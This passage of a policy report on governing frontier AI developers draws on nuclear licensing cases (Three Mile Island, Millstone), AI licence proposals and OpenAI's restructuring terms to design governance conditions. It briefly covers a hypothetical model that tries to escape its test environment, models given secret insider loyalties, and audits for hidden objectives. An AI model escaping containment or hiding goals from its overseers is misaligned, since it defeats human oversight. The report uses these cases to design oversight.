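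| Follow the company's own safety framework | The company skipped a required test or approval | A bank that exceeds its own risk limit |
| Pass worrying results to the board | When the executive knew, and when the directors did | The chief risk officer's duty to report emerging risks |
| Release only models whose risk is acceptable | What risk is acceptable, and which tests would have revealed it | None as unsettled |

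A statute could impose the first five duties now, but an executive could perform all of them and still release a dangerous model. The duty to follow the framework would also reward vague wording, as the Delaware oversight duty does.

For the last duty, a regulator could compare the executive with her peers. If four of the five leading developers ran a test for biological weapons knowledge and the fifth did not, the fifth would have to explain why. The comparison fails if all five skip the test, and it might discourage a company from trying a better method that no one else uses. A fairer rule would judge the executive on what developers knew at the time, and require her to record the evidence, any disagreement among staff and her reasons for going ahead. The regulator could then penalise a decision that ignored the evidence without having to show that it knew the right decision itself.

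Who is held responsible for a release matters as much as the standard they must meet. Suppose the head of safety objects in writing to a release and the chief executive overrules her. She has probably taken reasonable steps, and if his statement of responsibilities doesn't mention releases, the regulator may have nobody to pursue. The statute should therefore assign responsibility for releases to the person who makes the decision. The chief executive could still release the model, but he would be accountable for the decision.

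The British cases were also slow. TSB's system failed in April 2018, and the PRA fined Abarca in April 2023. Staley's dispute over the 2019 letter ended in 2025. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time, so a fine would come much too late to affect the next release. The regulator's power to refuse or withdraw approval of the person in charge would probably matter more, but to use it the regulator must be confident enough to judge that person's competence.

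## How do nuclear regulators judge the people who run a plant?

American nuclear regulators have kept reactors shut while deciding whether a company's managers were competent and honest enough to operate them. In the two best-known cases, at Three Mile Island and Millstone, the companies replaced senior managers, and at Three Mile Island the regulator made the owner keep a board committee. The reviews took years, though, and the customers of both companies could not switch to a rival.

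### What a licence lets the regulator demand

Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can demand the information it needs to judge an applicant's character and technical and financial qualifications (U.S. Code's *License applications*). It can also attach conditions to the licence. Section 184 bars an owner from transferring a licence without the NRC's written consent, even indirectly by selling control of the company that holds it.

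Part 50 of the NRC's regulations requires an applicant for an operating licence to describe its organisation, who has authority over what, and the qualifications for each post. Before issuing the licence, the NRC must find that the applicant is qualified and that there is reasonable assurance the plant will not endanger the public. A company that wants to buy a plant must show that it is qualified too.

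Part 50 does not define character, so the NRC has worked out its meaning in individual cases. In NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) on Three Mile Island, the test covered a company's candour, willingness to follow the rules and acceptance of responsibility for safety. The commissioners looked for a pattern of conduct, including how the company had corrected its mistakes, and considered only acts rationally connected to running a plant safely.

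James Asselstine, one of the commissioners, explained in his dissent that character matters to a safety regulator because the NRC depends on what the company tells it. Inspectors can check only a small part of what happens at a plant.

Character review is separate from the "fitness for duty" rules in Part 26, which concern whether individual workers are sober and rested. An operator can be both and still falsify a record. The Part 26 rules require random drug and alcohol tests and normally limit work to 16 hours in any 24.

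Britain puts more weight on how a company is organised. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every site licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. Condition 36 requires the operator to maintain enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety (ONR's *LC 36*). Operators document the structure, staffing and skills they need in a "nuclear baseline" and assess each proposed change against it (ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline*).

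An operator that wanted to cut its safety department by a third would therefore have to assess the effect first. A similar condition for AI developers would have applied in 2024, when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems. Another British condition requires the operator to consult a nuclear safety committee and to tell ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice. The British government has accepted proposals that will change who grants site licences and how.

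### Three Mile Island Unit 1

Unit 1 at Three Mile Island closed for refuelling in February 1979, a month before the accident at Unit 2 next door. In July the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut because the agency lacked reasonable assurance that the plant could operate safely. One reason was doubt about the management of its operator, Metropolitan Edison. The NRC expected a licensing board, a panel that hears cases for the agency, to decide in just under a year, but the case went on for more than five years.

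In August 1981 the board found the management good enough, subject to ten conditions. By then a consultant marking the NRC's April examinations for senior reactor operators had noticed similar and sometimes identical answers from two shift supervisors. Both men admitted cheating and resigned. The board reopened the case and appointed Gary Milhollin as special master to hear the evidence.

In *TMI-1 Restart Board Partial Initial Decision on Cheating*, Kenneke (1982) reported that two more operators had given nearly identical answers on company quizzes. On another quiz, three people had misspelled "challenge" as "challange". A plant engineer admitted answering a question at the coffee machine during an examination, but said he could not remember who had asked it. In 1979 a supervisor at Unit 2 had handed in a take-home test that a subordinate had partly written. The company moved the supervisor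 out of operations, yet the station manager had certified to the NRC that he had met its training requirements.

Milhollin and the board heard the same evidence and often disagreed. He thought the training programme inadequate, while the board thought it adequate with closer supervision. He recommended prosecuting the two supervisors, but the board saw no safety benefit in that. Their sharpest disagreement concerned Michael Ross, the manager of operations at Unit 1, and depended heavily on whom they believed. A former employee said Ross had boasted of keeping the examination proctor out of the room. Milhollin believed the former employee and distrusted Ross's manner as a witness, while the board concluded that other people had understood the remark differently.

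The board estimated that about 10% of the operators had cheated, but decided in July 1982 that the plant could restart. It required two years of outside audits of the training programme, unannounced internal inspections and routine checks for copied answers. It also criticised the NRC for its own lax examinations.

A more serious allegation took longer to resolve. Harold Hartman, a former Unit 2 operator, said that before the accident, staff there had falsified tests of how fast water was leaking from the reactor's cooling system. Under the plant's technical limits, operators had to shut the reactor down if unidentified leaks exceeded one gallon a minute and they could not fix the problem within four hours. According to another NRC *Memorandum and Order* (February 1985), the agency referred the allegation to the Justice Department in 1980 and suspended its own inquiry. The board therefore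 had almost no evidence about the allegation when it ruled on the company's management in 1981.

Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge in 1984 and no contest to six others. That July the NRC's staff concluded that they would probably have judged the company unfit if, during the hearings, they had known its whole pattern of conduct. But they accepted its successor, GPU Nuclear, which the same parent company had set up to run its reactors.

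### What the owner had to change

The parent company, General Public Utilities, offered most of the changes itself as the case continued. In 1983 it moved GPU Nuclear's president to non-nuclear work. It also agreed to add three outside directors to GPU Nuclear's board. They would form a Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee, which would have its own staff and send its reports to the NRC and the public. The NRC then made it a condition that the company keep the committee unless the agency agreed otherwise. In the terms used for AI developers, this was a structural requirement on a single company.

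The NRC's staff had at one point wanted to limit the reactor to 25% of its power, partly until the new committee was working. The commissioners decided that they no longer had doubts about management serious enough to justify the limit. They still ordered a gradual return to full power because the equipment had been idle for so long.

The agency also set conditions on individuals. Nobody who had operated Unit 2 before the accident, or held certain management posts there, could take a responsible job at Unit 1 without the NRC's approval. This condition exempted Ross by name. An NRC appeal board barred an instructor, Charles Husted, from supervising the training of some staff, although he was not a party to the case. The commissioners later decided that he should have a chance to ask for a hearing. His case shows that a condition on a company's licence can damage the career of someone who has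 had no chance to answer the charge.

The organisation that applied to restart the plant was much larger than the one that had run it, according to figures GPU Nuclear gave the NRC in 1984.

| Staff working on Unit 1 | Before the accident | 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | about 315 | about 915 |
| Managers, technical staff and licensed operators | 127 | 435 |
| Training staff (whole site before the accident) | 7 | 55 |

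Of the company's twelve most senior people, eight had joined the group after the accident.

On 29 May 1985 the commissioners voted to allow the restart, with only Asselstine against. He argued that they had treated each offence separately and been "satisfied with shuffling around individuals". He pointed out that GPU Nuclear itself had violated procedures during the clean-up of Unit 2, and that a contractor there had suffered retaliation for raising safety concerns. He also thought the company had improved its training mainly because further failures would have delayed the restart. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, replied that the faults of 1979 had been corrected and that the organisation was now different and better (Los Angeles Times (1985)).

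Asselstine is probably right about motive, but motive matters less than he thought if the regulator can keep up the pressure. A company that trains its staff well only because the NRC is watching still has well-trained staff. The danger is that its training may get worse once inspectors turn their attention elsewhere.

Legal challenges delayed the restart until October 1985, more than six and a half years after the plant had closed. The management review accounts for only part of that time. In 1981 a corrosive chemical damaged the steam generators, and the repairs took years. The law required the NRC to lift the shutdown order once it had resolved the concerns behind the order. Most voters in a non-binding referendum in three nearby counties had opposed the restart, but the commissioners said they had to apply the laws Congress had passed.

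### Millstone and the treatment of employees

The Millstone plant in Connecticut had three reactors, and its owner, Northeast Utilities, had a reputation for punishing employees who reported problems. One of its engineers, George Galatis, had complained that the plant was moving hot fuel out of a reactor sooner than its licence allowed. His story reached the cover of *Time* in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were shut down.

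The NRC put Millstone in a category of plants that needed a vote of the commissioners to restart (NRC (1997)). In August 1996 it ordered the company to hire an outside contractor to check that the reactors matched their approved designs. An agency review then found that the work environment and management failures had mainly caused the continuing problems with employees' concerns (NRC (1996)). On 24 October the NRC ordered the company to write a plan to address safety concerns and prevent retaliation, and to hire an independent third party to oversee it.

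Northeast proposed Little Harbor Consultants as the monitor, and the NRC approved. The consultants, the company and NRC staff then met regularly in public near the plant to discuss progress (NRC). Northeast paid for the monitor, as an AI developer would under the White House accord, but the NRC could reject the company's choice and heard the monitor's findings directly.

Unit 3 restarted in the summer of 1998, a little over two years after it closed. Unit 2 restarted in May 1999 after being closed for more than three years, and Unit 1 never reopened. The NRC's staff recommended closing the employee-concerns order in January 1999 (Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*). Commissioner Merrifield agreed, citing the company's plans for further independent audits and evidence that the handling of concerns had improved since Unit 3's restart (NRC (1999)).

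The company changed its managers and brought in outside help. Marty Bowling, a vice president at a Virginia utility, led the recovery of Millstone's Unit 2 with the full authority of a Northeast officer. He blamed "ineffective leadership" for Millstone's problems but told Nuclear Engineering International that, besides replacing its leaders, the company had to rebuild its systems for training, correcting faults and listening to staff.

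Millstone's later record is good. In 2020, NRC inspectors spent more than 8,000 hours on inspection and related work there and found eight violations, none serious enough to change their view that the plant was safe, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). The plant changed owners in 2001, so the 1996 orders explain only part of this record.

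### Plants that rivals could not hurt

Both owners were regulated monopolies during these shutdowns. When a reactor was idle, they bought electricity elsewhere, and state regulators could let them recover much of the cost from customers. Under NRC rules, utilities that recover their costs through regulated rates do not have to prove that they are financially qualified for an operating licence.

The shutdowns did hurt shareholders. GPU Nuclear estimated that each further month of delay at Three Mile Island would cost customers $6.7 million and reduce shareholders' earnings by about $5 million. Northeast Utilities stopped paying dividends in 1997. But competitors could not take either company's customers during the shutdowns, whereas an AI developer that had to stop selling its best model for two years might lose its whole business.

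The economist Catherine Hausman studied what happened when nuclear plants lost this protection. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors, including Three Mile Island Unit 1 and Millstone, to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the same difference-in-differences method as the bank studies to compare reactors that utilities sold with those they kept. She found that after the sales, safety improved on measures such as emergency shutdowns, and the plants generated more electricity. She argues that safety improved because incidents are expensive for a plant whose revenue depends on the market (Hausman 2014, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear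 safety is no worse*). If electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses almost $1 million of revenue for every day it is closed.

Researchers dispute the size of the improvement. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research. The estimated effect of the sales on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. Badly run plants may also have had more room to improve under any owner, and the buyers included large companies experienced in running many reactors. Neither side found that competition made plants less safe, though emergency shutdowns are a poor guide to the chance of a rare catastrophe.

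This evidence is less reassuring for AI than it looks. The plants that were sold kept their licences and NRC inspectors, and each sale needed the agency's consent. The study therefore shows that compulsory safety rules can survive competition, but not whether voluntary ones would have. Electricity is also the same whoever makes it, so a reactor that closes for a month of extra maintenance loses a month's revenue and then sells its power at the same price as everyone else. The owner pays for an accident but does not fall behind competitors by being careful, whereas AI developers fear that a month's delay for safety will leave them with a worse product than their rivals.

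### Conditions that AI developers would have to match

The NRC could examine managers in such depth partly because it had few plants to watch. The United States has a little over fifty nuclear sites but only five leading frontier developers, so a regulator could know each developer at least as well.

The NRC also has at least two resident inspectors at each site, who can go where they like and talk to anyone. No AI law stations a government inspector permanently at a developer, although ARI's blueprint proposes it. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are the closest equivalent, but they have no power to order changes and depend on the companies for access. A regulator would also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models as well as NRC inspectors understand reactors, because the developers pay much more.

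Shutting down an AI company is harder to define than shutting down a plant. The government could order a developer to stop serving a model from its own computers, which is how most of the leading American models run. But it could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A developer that withdrew a model from sale might still use it internally to build the next one, so an effective order would have to cover training and internal use as well as sales.

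The NRC closed Three Mile Island Unit 1 because it lacked assurance that the plant was safe, and the company had to satisfy the agency before restarting it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a model, and Anthropic's draft would require it to persuade a judge. Neither proposal would let an official stop a developer because its managers had lied or punished a whistleblower, which is roughly why Three Mile Island and Millstone stayed closed.

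A long review would also harm an AI developer far more than a nuclear plant's owner. Unit 1 produced the same electricity in 1985 as in 1979, but a model that sat idle for six years would be worthless, and six months might be enough for a developer to lose its lead. The threat of closure would therefore frighten a developer more but be less credible, because officials might hesitate to ruin a company worth $1 trillion over a dispute about its managers' honesty. Regulators could use smaller penalties, like the 25% power limit, but they would have to decide much faster than the NRC did.

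Replacing the managers might also be harder at an AI developer. Northeast could borrow Bowling because his usual employer did not compete with it for customers, but the companies best placed to lend an AI developer a head of safety are its rivals.

Evidence of bad character, however, would look much the same at an AI developer. In both nuclear cases, the regulator could tell that something was wrong from copied answers, falsified tests and frightened employees, without having to measure the chance of a meltdown. An AI regulator could look for misreported test results and punished whistleblowers.

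## How could an AI licence carry governance conditions?

The US nuclear regulator can set conditions on how a company is run because the company needs a licence from it to operate. AI developers in the United States need no licence to train or sell a model. Several people proposed requiring one in 2023 and 2024, but they focused more on tests and safeguards than on who runs the company.

### The licence that Washington considered

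On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI projects above a certain scale of capability, with the power to withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Two years later he told another Senate committee that making developers get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a federal law also gives the government no power to block a release.

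In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a short framework for AI legislation. An independent body would have licensed companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep its licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting accidents. These requirements are procedural, so a founder could have met them all and still made every decision alone. Congress never enacted the framework. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that replaced the licence with a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy.

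*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treated a licence as one option among several. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, because a model can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly. They said the government could empower an authority to penalise developers that broke safety standards, or license the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development. They also warned that a regulator could stifle innovation or move too slowly. State laws and the EU's AI Act have since adopted reporting duties and penalties, but no American law has adopted licensing.

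The most detailed design is *Certified Safe* (2024), which copies the Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new types of aircraft. Before training a model above a large computing threshold, the developer would need an authorisation covering its schedule, expected capabilities and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. The approval would set conditions for deployment and for safeguards afterwards.

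*Certified Safe* conceded that this would be hard to carry out. Nobody had a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to release, or reliable experiments to test them, and a developer could use a model internally without approval. The paper called for governments and researchers to solve such problems before anyone adopted approval regulation.

Washington has since moved away from the idea. Tech Policy Press reported that some Trump administration officials publicly compared a planned review of frontier models to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, but that the drafts ruled this out. PBS reported that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May 2026 because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*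 (2026). It lets developers choose to give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

An executive order cannot stop Congress from creating a licence, but this one suggests that the president would resist. The FRONTIER Act would license the outside organisations that verify developers' safety work, but not the developers themselves.

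### Licensing a model or a company

The US licenses both products and companies in aviation. The FAA certifies each type of aircraft, and *Certified Safe* borrowed this part of the system. The FAA also certifies each airline, which must have qualified people in certain posts, including a director of safety and a director of operations.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows why approving the product may not be enough. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017. After two crashes, Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control system involved in the crashes. The FAA had judged the aircraft partly on information that only Boeing had. An AI regulator that approved models would also depend on developers for information, perhaps even more than the FAA did, because it would have less experience of what a normal test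 result looks like.

Licensing a company doesn't ensure that its models are safe, since a well-run company can still release a dangerous one. But governance conditions, such as requirements for the board, have to apply to a company rather than a model.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that the law should apply to a developer based on characteristics of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, and not on whether one of its models passes a technical threshold. They gave the $1 billion figure only as an illustration.

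One objection to computing thresholds is that they can miss capable models. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that did better when it used more computing power to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing power used to generate artificial training data. Developers could exploit any ambiguity to keep a model just under the threshold.

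Ball and Ramakrishnan's other argument, that some dangers have little to do with the properties of any one model, matters more for governance. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or secretly abolish "a core internal governance mechanism" meant to prevent such failures. A rule about models would not address any of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal process can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory.

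One objection was that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. They replied that banking law already treats businesses under common control as one. They had no good answer to the possibility that small companies might one day build very dangerous models cheaply.

Ball and Ramakrishnan took no position on licensing. They thought some transparency rules were warranted and otherwise described a range of requirements without endorsing any. In the middle of the range, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. At the far end, developers would be regulated like nuclear plants, with operating licences and constant inspection. They said they might disagree with each other about where on the range the law should be.

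Their argument therefore supports attaching governance conditions to the company, but an ordinary statute could impose the same conditions and enforce them with fines. A licence would also put the burden of proof on the developer, as it did on the owner of Three Mile Island, which matters most when the company holds the evidence.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI already operates under a permission that came with governance terms. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, which in OpenAI's case means everyone, and California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in California.

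In 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, the nonprofit would have become a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object to the revised plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists that state's conditions, and the California Department of Justice (2025) set out its own in a signed memorandum.

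The strongest conditions concern the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also required a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, who is an observer on the company's board but not a member, must receive everything the directors regularly see.

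On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests. The Federal Reserve never gave bank risk committees an instruction like this.

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, still has power over the company's board, though it owns only about 26% of the company (LAist put the stake at $130 billion). The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that vote for directors. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not also directors of the company. All this depends on a special class of shares, which the foundation's board can give up.

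OpenAI's foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. Delaware receives advance notice of significant governance changes. California can hire experts to review a proposed change at the foundation's expense, and senior staff must be available to meet state officials every quarter.

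Notice gives officials time to object to a change, but they have no power to refuse it and would have to go to court to challenge it. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and has no schedule of fines.

Delaware and California had most of their bargaining power in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. They could not have imposed the same terms on Meta, which was never a charity. A licence would cover every developer, and the regulator would keep its bargaining power as long as a developer needed the licence.

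### A year under the conditions

OpenAI has complied with the most visible term, which required its foundation to have a second director who does not sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board.

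The same page reports that OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, and that board chair Bret Taylor runs a company that partners with OpenAI. The California memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI's directors to be independent but lets the board decide who qualifies. These ties might be harmless, but an outsider would be better placed than the board to judge that.

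The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. This suggests that formal control is real but hard to use against a popular chief executive. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen therefore put it a little too strongly when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

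OpenAI's safety committee has the final word on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*. No public account describes the committee halting a release, which could mean that it approves whatever it receives or that managers fix problems before seeking its approval. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee's work has so far given them little of either.

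The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, when there was no launch for the committee to veto. But the committee's authority to oversee safety practices extends to development, so it could have examined the testing arrangements beforehand. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks, shortly before the incident. California's terms require notice of changes to the committee's powers, but not of changes to the staff it relies on.

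California and Delaware are both investigating OpenAI. California served the company with a subpoena in late September 2026. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) presents it as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, not as enforcement of the restructuring terms. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has served a subpoena too. Neither state has yet asked a court to enforce the conditions, so nobody knows how a judge would treat a breach.

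### A specimen licence with five conditions

Officials may never be willing to revoke a leading developer's licence, so the licence should also allow smaller sanctions. Banking offers a good model. In 2018, after staff at Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its board oversight and risk management. Customers kept their accounts, and the Fed lifted the cap only in 2025. An AI regulator could similarly cap the computing power a developer uses for training while leaving its existing products on sale.

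The specimen licence below would belong to the developer and to any parent company that controls it. The periods in it are illustrative.

| Condition | What the regulator inspects | What counts as a breach | Sanction short of revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent committee approves each major release and each risky internal use | Minutes, the papers members received, and the underlying test results | Going ahead without a vote, withholding a result, or hiding a member's ties | The company withdraws the model, or returns it to its earlier level of access, until the committee votes properly |
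| A named executive answers for the licence | The executive's statement of responsibilities and signed release decisions | Leaving the post empty for 30 days, or signing a misleading statement | A personal fine, and no new releases until the regulator approves a successor |
| Internal audit reports to the board | The audit plan, budget, access rights and overdue findings | Managers block or edit a report, or the board lets a serious finding pass its deadline | An outside review at the company's expense |
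| The regulator approves changes of control | The share register, voting agreements and amendments to the company's charter | Completing a deal, or reducing the committee's powers, without consent | A freeze on the votes attached to the new shares |
| Staff have a protected channel to the regulator | Reports, severance agreements and interviews with departing staff | Punishing or trying to identify someone who reported, or forbidding reports by contract | Reinstatement with back pay, and an outside monitor |

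The first condition requires the committee to vote in favour, because a committee that can only object may find out too late. It covers internal use because of incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The regulator, unlike OpenAI's board, would define who counts as independent.

A licence could require managers to report relevant safety results to the committee that approves releases. For example, a new model might try to escape its test environment in 3 runs out of 40, but managers give the committee only the average safety score, and it approves the release. The regulator compares the managers' paper with the laboratory's records and finds the omission. The company has broken the licence even if the model never harms anyone. If the committee had seen the result and approved the release anyway, there would be no breach. Because the condition covers only what the committee is told, the regulator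 can enforce it without deciding how safe the model is, but it cannot correct a committee that judges badly.

An accountable executive has to certify that the committee's papers are complete, and in this example would answer for the missing result. The chief executive is the natural choice, since a junior executive might sign whatever the chief executive wanted. The ban on releases during a vacancy is meant to prevent a gap like the one at Silicon Valley Bank.

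**Internal audit.** The committee sees only the information that reaches it, and the regulator can inspect only occasionally. Internal auditors work at the company all year, so they could check whether it runs every test it promises in its safety framework. Schuett conceded that managers can capture such a unit. The licence could reduce this risk by letting only the board hire, pay or dismiss the head of audit.

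Finding auditors who understand the work would be harder. A developer's own staff know its systems but may want to return to the teams they audit. Outside contractors have less to lose by criticising managers, but each contractor with access to model weights is another person who could leak or steal them. A small permanent team that brings in specialists for particular audits seems a reasonable compromise. Yearly audits would miss most of what happens at a company that releases a model every few months, so some audits should start when a model reaches a set level of capability.

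British financial regulators can already require a bank to commission and pay for a report from an outside expert. This sanction is cheap enough that officials would probably use it.

OpenAI's terms give California 21 days' notice of a change of control, but a licence could require consent, as nuclear licences do. American law requires anyone who wants control of a bank to notify its regulator 60 days in advance, and the regulator can refuse. In some cases, the law presumes that a holder of only 10% of the votes has control. An AI licence should also count votes and the right to appoint directors, because a special share can give its holder control for almost no investment. The consent requirement should cover any decision by a body like the OpenAI Foundation to give up its controlling shares. British financial regulators can suspend the votes of shares bought without approval, which denies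 the buyer control without disrupting the business.

After the Hugging Face breach, fifteen states asked OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal. Under American nuclear law, once a worker shows that a safety report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. An AI licence could include the same rule and extend it to outside evaluators. Reports might contain valuable secrets, so they should go to officials with security clearance rather than a general inbox.

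### Insiders who try to seize power

The specimen licence is designed for executives who cut corners but would generally obey the law. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers people who would not. In the past, anyone who seized power needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but advanced AI might do much of their work. The paper warns of AI systems loyal to a single leader, models with secret loyalties trained in by an insider, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful abilities. It recommends rules against AI systems helping with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, strong information security, and sharing access to powerful systems among several independent parties.

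A licence could make some of this compulsory. It could require two people to authorise any use of the most capable models without their normal safeguards, and the company to keep logs that its managers cannot alter. Internal auditors would check the logs, and the regulator would check a sample. It would also be easier to detect a company secretly abolishing a governance check, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, because an inspector would notice that the committee had stopped meeting.

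Audits for secret loyalties are at an early stage. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. If that result holds more generally, a licence would have to give inspectors access to both. A loyalty hidden by a skilled insider could also be much harder to find than a goal planted for an experiment.

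Most of the sanctions in the specimen licence would be useless against someone who expected to control the government that imposed them. An insider might also corrupt the auditors' AI systems. He might seize power without buying a share or releasing a model, so neither the control condition nor a veto on releases would stop him. The licence would help mainly earlier, by forcing a plotter to recruit more people, such as the second person who authorises access and the auditor who reads the logs. Each of them would have a protected way to tell the regulator. Davidson and his co-authors counted heads of state among the possible plotters, so at least some of those reports should go to Congress as well as to the regulator.

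## Would a mandate bind a founder who controls the company?

An independent committee with a vote on releases is an effective check only if its members are willing to vote no. A founder who elects the directors can choose members who are unlikely to do so. The chief executives of Meta and SpaceX each hold a majority of the shareholder votes, so a mandate that doesn't work against a controlling founder would be ineffective at two of the five leading American developers.

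### A founder with 60% of the votes

Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes in a Delaware company whose nine directors stand for election every year. A new law requires a committee of three independent directors to approve each major release. The founder nominates a retired general who thinks America must stay ahead of China, an economist who has argued that safety rules cost more than they save, and an entrepreneur who believes boards should defer to founders. None has an employment, business or family tie to him or the company, so all three qualify as independent. They may hold these views sincerely.

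Now suppose a worrying test result changes the general's mind and he persuades the economist, so the committee refuses the release by two votes to one. In most Delaware companies, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without giving a reason. The founder uses his 60% to remove both directors, and two new members join the committee and approve the release. The company has obeyed the law. The founder would rarely have to go this far, because the general knows from the start that the founder can remove him for refusing. The Delaware oversight duty wouldn't help much either, since the directors did consider the danger.

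Something like the first half of this happened at Tesla, even though Elon Musk did not have a majority. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, accused him of misleading investors with a tweet about taking the company private. The settlement required Tesla to add two independent directors and set up a committee to oversee his public communications. One of the new directors was Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who had described himself that autumn as a very close friend of Musk. Ellison had his own money at risk through a large stake in Tesla, but few people would have picked him to restrain Musk.

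### Why the audit committee has no exemption

The main American stock exchanges accept that a controlling shareholder will choose the board. Nasdaq treats a company as controlled if one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, and it can leave executive pay and board nominations to people who aren't independent. Nasdaq reasons that majority owners have the right to select directors and control certain key decisions. When Facebook listed in 2012, it used the exemption to have the whole board, including Mark Zuckerberg, nominate directors.

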